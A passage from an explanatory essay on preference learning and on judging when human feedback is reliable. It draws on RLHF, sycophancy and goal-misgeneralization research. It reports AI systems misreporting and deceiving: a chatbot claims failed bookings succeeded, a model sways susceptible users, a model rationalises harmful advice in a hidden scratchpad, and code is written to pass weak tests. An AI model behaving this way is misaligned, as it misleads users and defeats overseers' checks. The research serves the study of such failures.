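In the example above, the assistant's opinion of what the customer wants never changes. Another temptation arises when an AI learns a person's preferences while acting on them, because its actions can then affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if banking is the right career, but becoming a doctor is worth only 1 if medicine is. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick a career by deciding whom to ask.

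Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change, on average, the reward function it ends up with. They also define a stricter standard, calling a process uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the learner can discover but not change. For example, asking a parent meets this standard if both parents always agree, because either answer then reveals the same fact.

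A chess example shows why the stricter standard matters. A coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Each goal still has a 50% chance after the swap, so the average doesn't change and the process is not riggable. But the program swaps the goals and loses on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

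Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid world. The learner starts one square from the father, two from the mother, and one from each of two prizes (a pile of money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor). Each step lowers its reward by 0.1. They compared a standard learner with one whose goal is fixed by what the mother would say, whether or not it asks her. The table counts the mother's answer as correct.

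| What the parents would say | What the standard learner does | Score it expects | True score | Score of the other learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father because he is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
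| Both the same, "banker" or "doctor" equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the learner already knows what the mother will say. It asks anyway, because only her spoken answer makes "banker" its official goal, and it wastes four steps on the way. In the second row, the learner knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids hearing it. A shopping assistant could similarly stop asking about budgets because the answers made its task harder. A checker that examined only the evidence the assistant received would find nothing wrong, so it should also look at which questions the assistant has stopped asking.

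The remedy is for the AI to aim at the answer the person would have given without its interference. Armstrong and colleagues describe an AI that must maximise whatever reward someone writes down and puts in an envelope in an hour's time. The AI could write the reward itself. If its goal is instead to maximise the reward people would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

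For the canteen assistant, this means estimating what the customer would have ordered without it. That is hard if she has used it every day for a year, because there may be no recent record of her choices without its help. The remedy could also exclude good influence. If the assistant tells her that the cake contains nuts, her new order is better evidence of what she wants than the one she would have placed without knowing this. Designers could allow for this by imagining that she orders without the assistant but with a fixed list of ingredients, though they would have to decide beforehand what to list.

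Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Even an uninfluenceable process would not have stopped the button game, because the assistant's beliefs there stay at 99% and 1% whatever it does. Preventing that requires a theory of preference that excludes wants the AI has created for its own convenience.

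### Another model as judge

A checker looking for an AI's influence can read everything the AI said, which is one advantage it has over the checker that could not detect the wellness talk. Williams and Carroll tried using this advantage in experiments with simulated users. They gave the transcripts to another language model, GPT-4o-mini, and removed the conversations it judged harmful before training on the users' ratings.

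In one experiment, a user asks a chatbot to book something, such as a flight, through a tool that the user can't see and that always fails. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so without a filter it learned to say that the booking had gone through. With the filter, it largely stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter's judge was less likely to detect this, and real users would find it harder to notice.

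Williams and Carroll tried four versions of the filter. One used a general instruction to look for harm, and another used a written list of principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. The fourth kept the flagged conversations as examples of what not to do. Most versions reduced the harm in some settings, but none was clearly best. In therapy-style conversations, the judge detected most of the bad advice, but the chatbot still learned to give bad advice by training on the borderline cases the judge let through.

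Mixing in ordinary safety training worked no better. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it barely reduced harmful advice in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was under control.

The chatbot also learned to target susceptible users without being told they were gullible. In one test, susceptible users differed from the rest only in liking red instead of blue. The chatbot learned to manipulate the users who liked red, and did so faster than when it had a description of their character. In another test, the two groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by their later replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. A checker that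 gave extra protection only to people who seemed vulnerable would miss some of the targets.

Reading the model's reasoning might not help either. When Williams and Carroll had a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. A checker that trusted the scratchpad would have concluded that the model was acting in the user's interest.

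These were small models from 2024, and a stronger judge would probably catch more. But the judge was also answering a very broad question, whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful. A reliability condition could be narrower, for example by requiring that the user knew the booking had failed when they gave their rating. In the booking setting, both the lie and the remark about the weather would fail this test, because both leave the user unaware of the error. The checker could apply the test by comparing the tool's log with what the chatbot told the user. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a chatbot would get around the narrower test too.

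### Human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people instead of simulated users. They used RLHF to train one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Then 35 people checked the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students checked the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

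| Task and source of reward in training | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes on general chatbot answers | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs became hardly any more correct, so most of the extra approval was mistaken. On the question task, the trained model invented statistics or defended a wrong answer more consistently. The model trained on the programming task wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators had time to write. Evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on each of these programs, compared with 540 before the training, so they were not checking less carefully.

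Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector did little better than chance on programs from the model trained with RLHF, although a similar detector had been almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. A detector that passes a test on a model trained to deceive may therefore fail when training produces deception unintentionally.

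But there is good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF caused the results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind them and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model for the story questions never saw the story, so it could reward only how convincing an answer sounded. The model being trained saw only the story's opening, and they estimate that 86 to 88% of these openings did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

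Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the two question settings and switched to a newer base model. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They had enough compute to correct only this setting, and they did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiment provides much evidence about how strongly this incentive affects models in practice.

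Still, the evaluators did accept more wrong answers from a model that had learned to please a judge with no access to the facts. Before trusting a rating, a checker should therefore look at what information the rater or reward model had access to. If that didn't include the facts, an increase in approval may show only that the AI has become more persuasive. Giving judges all the facts seems to have worked better here than any lie detector could have.

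### Flattery in deployed chatbots

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

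*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that before the model's release, some of OpenAI's testers thought it seemed slightly "off", but users who tried it rated it well, and the company released it. When the two sources of evidence conflicted, OpenAI trusted the one that the model's flattery could most easily influence. A checker with a written rule for such conflicts would have flagged the users' ratings, or at least delayed the release until someone found out why the testers were uneasy.

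Anthropic has since looked for more serious kinds of influence in conversations with its model Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without the researchers reading them individually, for those that might leave a person with false beliefs, value judgments that were not really their own, or actions that did not fit their values. Influence of this kind, as the paper defines it, resembles an override, since both concern people who end up acting against what they value. But the researchers could not observe people's values, so they mostly measured the potential for harm.

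Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed some potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those on software. Usually, users asked Claude to confirm their suspicions or tell them what to do, and it went along with them.

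Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of harm. The pattern changed when there were signs that harm had actually happened:

- If a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, the ratings were still better than average.
- If a user had acted against their values or accepted a judgment that was not their own, the ratings were much worse than average.

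This is probably because the signs of harm in the second group often included regret. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote for them, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me". Most people who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they had no reason to complain. A thumbs-down is therefore useful evidence of harm that the user has noticed, but a thumbs-up is much less informative because it may come from someone who is pleased with a mistake.

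These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that come closer to answering that. They randomly assigned 1,604 participants to flattering or less flattering AI responses about personal conflicts. Those who received flattering responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better and trusted the AI more. So the same response can change someone's attitude and raise the rating that a developer might use to judge it.

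A model trained on ratings does not necessarily inherit all of this bias. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a reward model of the kind used to train Claude, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit harmful replies from an assistant. Using the model to pick the best of up to 32 replies barely changed the share that were harmful. Its training had apparently removed some of the bias in raw user ratings, but had not taught it to avoid harmful replies.

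### Modelling what the rater believes

A checker can sometimes do more than discount a rating from a misled user. If it knows what the user believed, it can work out what the rating would have been if they had known the truth. Leon Lang, Davis Foote, Stuart Russell and colleagues (2024) developed the mathematics for this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, people rate what they think happened, based on the part they could see. The value they give to an observation o is

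U(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) G(s)

where G(s) is how good they would consider the full sequence of events s, and B(s | o) is how likely they think s is after seeing o. When they compare two observations, they favour the one with the higher U, with some random error.

Suppose a user considers a successful booking worth 10 and a failed one worth 0. When the chatbot says "You're booked!", she thinks there is a 95% chance this is true, so she rates the conversation 9.5. When the chatbot admits an error, she rates the conversation 0. Standard RLHF would give 9.5 points to a failed booking followed by a lie, and the chatbot would learn to lie.

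A system that models her beliefs treats the two ratings as equations. If S is the value of a successful booking and F the value of a failed one, then 0.95S + 0.05F = 9.5 and F = 0, so S = 10. The system can see from the tool's log that the booking failed, so it gives the lie 0 points. It could not have learned how much she values a successful booking if it had discarded her misleading rating.

The correction depends on modeling her beliefs accurately. If the system assumed that she believed the message only half the time, it would calculate that a successful booking was worth 19, and might take far too many risks to get one. The system also needs some conversations in which she learns of a failure. If the chatbot always says "You're booked!", the system has only the first equation, which holds whether she values success at 10 and failure at 0, or doesn't care if the booking goes through and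 values both at 9.5. Lang and colleagues proved that when the system has an accurate model of what people could see, their ratings sometimes determine their preferences almost completely, but that this kind of ambiguity remains in other realistic cases.

They also proved that if training on these ratings without such a model produces a policy that is not the best one, that policy must differ from the best policy in at least one of two ways. It may make people overestimate its performance more, for example by hiding error messages when it installs software. Or it may sacrifice some real performance to avoid looking worse than it is, for example by producing a long log that nobody wanted. A checker that looked only for false statements would miss the unnecessary log.

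Nobody can write down everything a user believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Patrick Forré, 2025) suggests that a system may not need an exact account, as long as its model of those beliefs is broad enough to cover whatever the user might believe. The paper proposes building such a model from the internal representations of a large language model. This idea is preliminary and requires the language model to represent people's misunderstandings as well as the facts.

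Another approach is to correct people's beliefs before they give a rating. *RLHS* (Kaiqu Liang, Haimin Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows raters a simulation of what would happen if they followed the AI's advice. In a shopping task, for instance, a rater might learn that the product lacks a feature they need. Human participants reached their goals more often and were more satisfied with chatbots trained on these ratings than with chatbots trained with ordinary RLHF. The method is useful when the consequences are easy to foresee, but less so when harm takes months to appear.

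A model of beliefs cannot correct for a change in what someone wants. If the canteen game makes a customer crave badges, she may know exactly how it works and still give it top marks. The checker would then need the theory of override to decide whether her craving counts.

Even for beliefs, the checker needs to know the facts. It can check a failed booking against the tool's log, but Sharma and colleagues found that Claude was most likely to distort users' beliefs about what other people think and feel. If a chatbot assures a user that a colleague secretly admires her, no log shows whether he does. The checker could flag her thumbs-up because the chatbot had no grounds for the claim, but it could not calculate the rating she would have given if she had known the truth.

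## Recognising situations the assumptions were not made for

People can be honest, well informed and free from any AI's influence, and still give poor evidence about what they want. This can happen when a question is about a situation unlike those in which they formed their preferences.

### How a concept comes apart

Suppose the canteen customer has always asked for natural food. In his 2019 agenda, Armstrong notes that people who use "natural" this way often assume that such products are also healthy, traditional and non-polluting. The customer has never had to say which of these qualities she cares about, because everything natural in the canteen has had all three. Then the canteen starts selling a yoghurt made from milk protein that microbes produce in steel tanks. It is as healthy as the old yoghurt and causes less pollution, but it isn't traditional. If the assistant offers it to her,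 she may sincerely answer that she only eats natural food, but the assistant would learn very little from this about whether she wants the new yoghurt.

A simplified version of Armstrong's formalism shows why. Give each product a 1 or a 0 for health (h), tradition (t) and cleanliness (c), and let the customer's liking for natural food be

w₁h + w₂t + w₃c

where the weights add up to 1 and none is negative. If every old product has all three qualities or none, it scores 1 or 0 whatever the weights are, so nothing she has said or chosen reveals them. The new yoghurt scores w₁ + w₃, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

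Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, call this model splintering. They argue that every human concept outside mathematics is a collection of features that usually occur together. Before the twentieth century, for example, people defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together. Medicine then separated these features, and people adopted a definition based on the brain. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

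A concept may extend to new situations in one obvious way or in several. In Daniel Filan's AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong points out that a car in a new colour is still a car, whereas "temperature" came to mean both a quantity in physics and how hot people feel. He counts the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extrapolation of a moral concept. He thinks no theory guarantees that extrapolation will succeed or that it will fail, so people have to find out by experiment.

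Armstrong also distinguishes preferences that people have not expressed in enough detail from preferences that are not yet defined. If the customer cares about health but never said so, one more question will reveal that. If she has never weighed health against tradition, she has no preference about the yoghurt to report, and asking her may create one. A checker should flag her answer in both cases, but more feedback helps only if she already has a preference.

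### Less weight for extreme situations

Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals include some extreme questions, such as what a person would want if plants were conscious. He would give the answers less weight because people have no experience of such a world and the usual links between concepts may no longer hold. It is unclear, for example, whether a conscious plant would still be a plant in the ordinary sense. Some of these preferences also rest on factual errors, such as the belief that reaching a goal will satisfy someone for years, when the satisfaction would soon fade.

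The discount applies however certain the person feels. The customer may insist, with a weight of 10, that she would rather go hungry than eat a conscious lettuce, while her everyday liking for salad has a weight of 3. If the system multiplies the 10 by 0.2 because the situation is so unfamiliar, her conviction counts for only 2, less than her liking for salad. Armstrong stresses that this discount is an assumption of the procedure, and that the person may make a very different one. He would also give ambiguous extreme situations a slightly negative value, so that an AI would tend to avoid creating them.

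Broken links between concepts are a better reason to discount what someone says about a situation than how strange or extreme the situation is. Most people have never lived through a nuclear war, but a system should not discount their wish to avoid one, because they know what death, pain and hunger mean, and these would be as bad in a nuclear war as they are elsewhere. A checker using this standard would discount what the customer says about conscious lettuce and accept what she says about the war.

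Even an ordinary value can be hard to apply to new situations. A reader of the agenda told Armstrong that he valued positive conscious experiences but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and did not see how standard machine learning could find out. Armstrong agreed that it could not do so yet. He thought the problem belonged to an earlier step, in which the system works out what a person's concepts refer to.

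### Smiling faces and a misplaced coin

In Armstrong's toy case, every photograph of a smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it and every photograph of an unsmiling face has "SAD". An AI that learns from these photographs could be learning to read faces or to read words. Then it sees an unsmiling face with "HAPPY" written across it. According to *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, an ordinary image classifier might well go by the word because it is more prominent. A better algorithm would produce both interpretations and ask a person which was meant. From the answer, it would learn what its goal is as well as how to label that picture.

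Aligned AI, where Armstrong worked by then, turned this into a test. An algorithm gets the labelled photographs plus unlabelled ones, some of which have a face and a word that conflict. It has to learn both classifications, which gets harder as conflicting pictures become rarer. Aligned AI's best result was 92.5% accuracy when 10% of the unlabelled pictures were conflicting. An algorithm that behaves mostly at random can score 75%.

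The unlabelled pictures also show which features matter. Armstrong gave AXRP the example of pictures that show either a 0 above a 0 or a 1 above a 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also be a feature. An algorithm that is then given a picture of a 0 above a 1 learns that the top and bottom digits can vary separately. Designers therefore don't have to list every ambiguity beforehand, provided the system receives some examples in which the features vary separately.

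The idea has also been tested in a video game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned to play levels of CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often missed it and ran to the end of the level. This happened less often if the coin's position had varied during training. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried an algorithm called ACE, which explores 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and forms two hypotheses about the goal. It can then pursue both goals, or have a person choose which of two pictures represents success.

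| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both possible goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.7% |

Forming a second hypothesis raised the success rate by about six points, and the person's answer raised it by another six. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, although the paper's subtitle is "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation". ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

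Other methods that generate several hypotheses proved fragile. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied two methods that train classifiers to agree on the labelled data and disagree on the unlabelled data. One worked best when the two cues always conflicted in the unlabelled data, and the other when the cues were unrelated. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the data did not suit the method, and by up to 20 with the second-best choice of model. Generating more than two hypotheses did not meaningfully improve the results.

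This is a difficulty for a checker, which has no control over how a new situation will mix the features. It also supports Armstrong's claim to AXRP that choosing between extrapolations is easier than having the right one among the candidates. He called asking a human a "practical stopgap for current systems".

Language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training in which the correct option was always A. The reward was right every time, but the model learned to choose by position, and its reasoning no longer matched the answers it selected. None of these experiments involved judging when a person's own words or choices are reliable, so they test only part of what a checker would need.

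### What a checker could watch

For each concept in a person's stated preferences, a checker could record the features that usually accompany it. If a yoghurt has only two of the three features of "natural", the checker would flag what the customer says about natural food as possibly unreliable for that product only. It would have to do this the first time it encountered such a product. Aligned AI's method needed many conflicting pictures, although the company eventually aimed to detect the conflict from a single picture, or even a predicted one.

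A checker could also watch for channels that stop agreeing, like the barometer and the thermometer in Armstrong's town. Suppose the customer's words and choices match at nine lunches out of ten for a year, then at only five of the first ten lunches after the menu changes. If the match rate were still nine in ten, the chance of five or fewer matches would be about 1 in 600. That is good reason to suspect an assumption has failed, though it doesn't show which channel became unreliable. Channels can also fail together and still agree, as they did after the wellness talk.

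Some questions are very different from those used to test the reliability conditions. A condition that works for lunches may not work for a question about organ donation, where the stakes are higher and the customer can't learn from repeated experience. The checker could record the range of questions used to test each condition and flag any question outside it. Hesitation may also be a clue. A commenter on Armstrong's work suggested that people feel torn when their values have splintered, and that an AI should ask for help in similar circumstances. But the customer feels no hesitation about conscious lettuce, so a checker could not rely on hesitation alone.

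It is hard to tell when a situation is too far from those the assumptions were made for, because this depends on the system as well as the question. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model that can share the same language model, training data and training objective. The first adds a small component that outputs a score, while the second derives the score from the language model itself. The second kind often did worse when the wording of the answers changed. A checker would therefore have to test the particular reward model in use, since a similar one may fail in different situations.

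Once a concept has splintered, Armstrong wants the AI to become more cautious. This is easy in the canteen, because the old yoghurt scores 1 whatever the customer's weights are, so the assistant can keep ordering it until it knows more. When no option does well on every interpretation, Armstrong suggests combining the interpretations with diminishing returns, so that the AI doesn't sacrifice one entirely for another. He admits that this doesn't really work when two interpretations are exact opposites.

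### Flagging anything unusual

A rival approach, which needs no theory of preferences, flags any input that looks unusual and leaves people to work out what it means. It would catch the new yoghurt but miss false evidence that looks familiar.

Another version looks for unusual causes of the evidence, without anyone having to define a preference or foresee a particular trick. Suppose an assistant normally earns five stars by serving a good lunch. A detector could record the assistant's internal activity when this happens and flag a five-star rating that comes with a different pattern, perhaps because the assistant talked the customer into it.

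*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors of this kind on models deliberately given quirks. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

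A system that could detect every unusual feature of a situation would still have to ignore most of them. Filan raised this problem with Armstrong, using the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record whose length reaches a new high almost every day. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance has never wanted one when the blockchain was as long as it will be tomorrow, so all the evidence so far fits the hypothesis that they will want a low balance from then on.

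Armstrong replied that people can easily tell that the blockchain is irrelevant. Filan asked how a program would know. Armstrong suggested averaging over the possibilities, since for every odd hypothesis in which a value reverses there is another in which it doubles. Filan objected that the average of valuing human happiness and valuing its opposite is zero, which would leave the AI indifferent. Armstrong then appealed to simplicity, to the fact that other human values don't suddenly reverse, and to what people would say if asked whether they wanted theirs to reverse. He acknowledged that using what people say requires an assumption about how their statements relate to their values.

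A theory lets designers write that assumption down. If a preference is a comparison in the customer's mental model, the length of the blockchain and the colour of the yoghurt pot matter only if she thinks about them. The theory also lets the checker explain its flag. It can report that "natural" and "traditional" no longer go together, so the assistant can ask about them, whereas a general detector could report only that the yoghurt is new.

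The designers' list of reasons may be incomplete, though. Perhaps the customer also likes natural food because it gives local farmers a living. If the canteen serves an imported yoghurt that is healthy, traditional and clean, a checker that relies on the theory would not flag it, while a general detector might flag it as unfamiliar. It would make sense to run both and have the assistant ask the customer about any anomaly the theory can't explain.

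### When the reliability conditions stop working

Reliability conditions also depend on concepts that can stop fitting new situations. For example, passing an attention check no longer shows that a respondent is a person, and someone alone with a chatbot may not be speaking in private.

Designers could train a checker on examples, but it might not learn the right concept. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee that the AI will report its beliefs honestly, even if the feedback is always correct during training. An AI that reports what it believes gives the same answers as one that reports what its evaluators would judge to be true, as long as the evaluators are right. Similarly, a trained checker might learn to predict its designers' verdicts instead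 of detecting bad evidence, and the difference would appear only where the designers are wrong. Such training may still succeed, and the theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the AI.

Training on the cases that distinguish two goals would help if someone could label those cases correctly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) assumes the reward is reliable in those cases, but acknowledges that in practice it may be wrong there. Armstrong described a similar circular problem on the AXRP podcast. If designers had a true account of human values, they could easily define reliable human feedback as feedback that points towards those values. But they need the feedback because they don't have such an account.

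A more optimistic commenter argued that any AI capable of doing science would notice when two hypotheses about its goal fit the evidence, then run an experiment to choose between them, such as asking a human. A more capable AI would probably notice more ambiguities. But asking a human works only if the answer is reliable in the new situation, which is the assumption in doubt.

A checker could monitor its own conditions and flag when "alone" and "in private" no longer coincide. It would still miss features that never varied during testing, because nothing would have shown that they mattered. Armstrong gives the example of an AI that learns to tell happy humans from sad ones and then replaces people with humanoid robots. The training data included only humans, so it contained no evidence against treating robots as happy humans.

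Armstrong answers such worries by arguing that nobody needs conditions that hold in every possible world. People move from one imperfect model to the next, he argues, and an AI needs to handle only the ambiguities it meets. On this view, a reliability condition should have a stated range and a date for retesting, much as Franklin and colleagues recommend regular tests on data that differ from the training data. Outside that range, the checker would treat the evidence as weaker and the assistant would act more cautiously. But people's first answers about anything new would then count for less, including answers about changes they urgently want to stop.

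## Testing the checker and limiting what it may do

A checker that gives less weight to people's answers about unfamiliar changes could ignore the people with the best reason to object. Its designers therefore need to know how often it is wrong and decide what it may do when it flags an answer as unreliable.

### Testing without an answer key

Developers can't test a preference checker the way they test a spam filter, against examples people have already sorted, because nobody has a sorted collection of true and false preferences. Yeh and Li (2025) faced this problem in *Clean First, Align Later*, which compares 13 ways of cleaning the preference data used to train chatbots. Without a record of which labels were right, they could not measure how many bad labels each method caught or how many good ones it flagged. Instead, they trained models on the cleaned data and had other models judge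 the results.

By this measure, removing suspect comparisons generally worked better than reversing them, and a majority vote among six reward models worked better than a single judge. But a better chatbot doesn't prove that a method found the wrong labels. When Yeh and Li read 50 comparisons that the vote had marked as unreliable, they found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, and that some of the labels were correct. A checker could therefore do well on this test by removing comparisons with poor prompts, without recognising any misleading answers.

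Researchers come closest to knowing what participants prefer when they induce those preferences with payments. Krajbich and colleagues used such induced values to test a brain decoder, and designers could test a checker for speech in a similar way. They might pay a participant $5 for every fruit token she collects and $1 for every cake token, then offer her a bonus if she convinces a listener that she prefers cake. They would know that her praise of cake was misleading, so they could count how often the checker caught such statements and how often it flagged honest ones. Because a participant who lies for a bonus knows what she wants, the test would provide little evidence of how well the checker works on people who deceive themselves or have no settled preference.

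Designers can also test a checker on deliberately corrupted or simulated data. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators who belonged to a majority or a minority and sometimes answered at random. On some of the 500 questions, the two groups had different honest answers. Standard methods for removing errors recovered the majority's answers but lost more of the minority's as the groups disagreed more often. A method that estimated a separate answer for each group recovered most of both. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated with their true reliability at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a standard method.

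This test covers only the kinds of corruption its designers choose. A checker that handles random answers may still miss the canteen customer, who says "fruit" in front of her colleagues regardless of what she wants.

Asking people the same question again after a delay can test the checker without invented answers. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points differently on separate occasions. They attributed 25 to the person having no real opinion, 14 to opinions made up on the spot, and 4 to problems with the rating task. In one case, an annotator rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

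A longer delay before re-asking makes people less likely to repeat an answer they remember, but gives them more time to change their minds. Re-asking also can't detect a lie that someone tells every time, or a consistent misunderstanding. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both would pass even though they are answering different questions.

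Independent human judges could also read the evidence and decide whether to believe it. Their agreement with the checker is informative, but the majority's judgment can't be treated as the correct answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined disagreements about whether posts were hateful or only offensive. Annotators who chose different labels overlapped in the words they highlighted as evidence about as much as those who chose the same label (0.59 and 0.57 on average, respectively). They seem to have read the posts in the same way but used different thresholds for calling them hateful.

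Judges may also agree because they share an error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgments in the same direction. They have not shown that this happens, but they show that averaging more ratings would not remove such a shift. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) adds that projects can achieve high agreement scores by removing the people or labels that differ. *Omni-Reward* (2025) discarded 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on which output was better. Testing a checker only on the remaining samples would leave out the questions that divide people.

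### What a flag is worth when bad evidence is rare

Suppose these tests show that a checker catches 90% of corrupted answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If it screens 10,000 answers, of which 200 are corrupted, it will flag 180 of the corrupted answers and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. Only 27% of the 670 flagged answers will be corrupted.

Removing all the flagged answers leaves 9,330, of which 20 are corrupted. This lowers the corruption rate from 2% to about 0.2%, but it also discards 490 sound answers. A company with millions of ratings might accept that loss, but an assistant with a single user has much less evidence to spare.

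The same checker can be much more trustworthy with answers from one source than with answers from another. Pew Research Center counted survey respondents as bogus if they claimed to live outside the country, gave several irrelevant answers, took the survey more than once, or approved of everything. The table applies the invented checker to the rates Pew found, treating each bogus respondent as one corrupted answer.

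| Source of answers | Corrupted before | Flags that are right | Corrupted after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced poll | 7% | 58% | 0.8% |
| Opt-in panels | 5% | 49% | 0.6% |
| The example above | 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Panels recruited by address | 1% | 15% | 0.1% |

When corruption is rare, reducing false alarms does more for the accuracy of flags than catching more corruption. If the checker in the example caught every corrupted answer, the share of correct flags would rise only from 27% to 29%. If it instead wrongly flagged 2.5% of sound answers rather than 5%, the share would rise to 42%.

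### When false flags fall on one group

Losing 490 sound answers does little harm if the checker picks them roughly at random. Suppose the 10,000 answers are about whether the canteen should stop serving meat, and 980 of the 9,800 sound answers, or 10%, are in favour. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers on each side, support stays at 10%.

But the checker might flag only supporters, because their opinion is unusual. If all 490 false flags fell on them, support among the remaining sound answers would drop to 5.3%. The checker would still catch 90% of the corruption and wrongly flag 5% of the sound answers, so its test results would look the same. Removing the flagged answers would have moved the result by nearly five percentage points, while the 200 corrupted answers could have moved it by at most 1.8.

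Real filters change who remains in a sample. The survey in *Understanding, Trusting, and Applying Scientific Insights to Improve Your Health* excluded 218 people who failed at least two of three attention checks. The 705 people it kept were clearly older and had slightly higher incomes than those it excluded, though the groups did not differ significantly in gender or education. In a German panel, Rettig and Blom (2024) found that attention varied with age, gender, education and device. They conclude that removing inattentive respondents would probably bias the sample.

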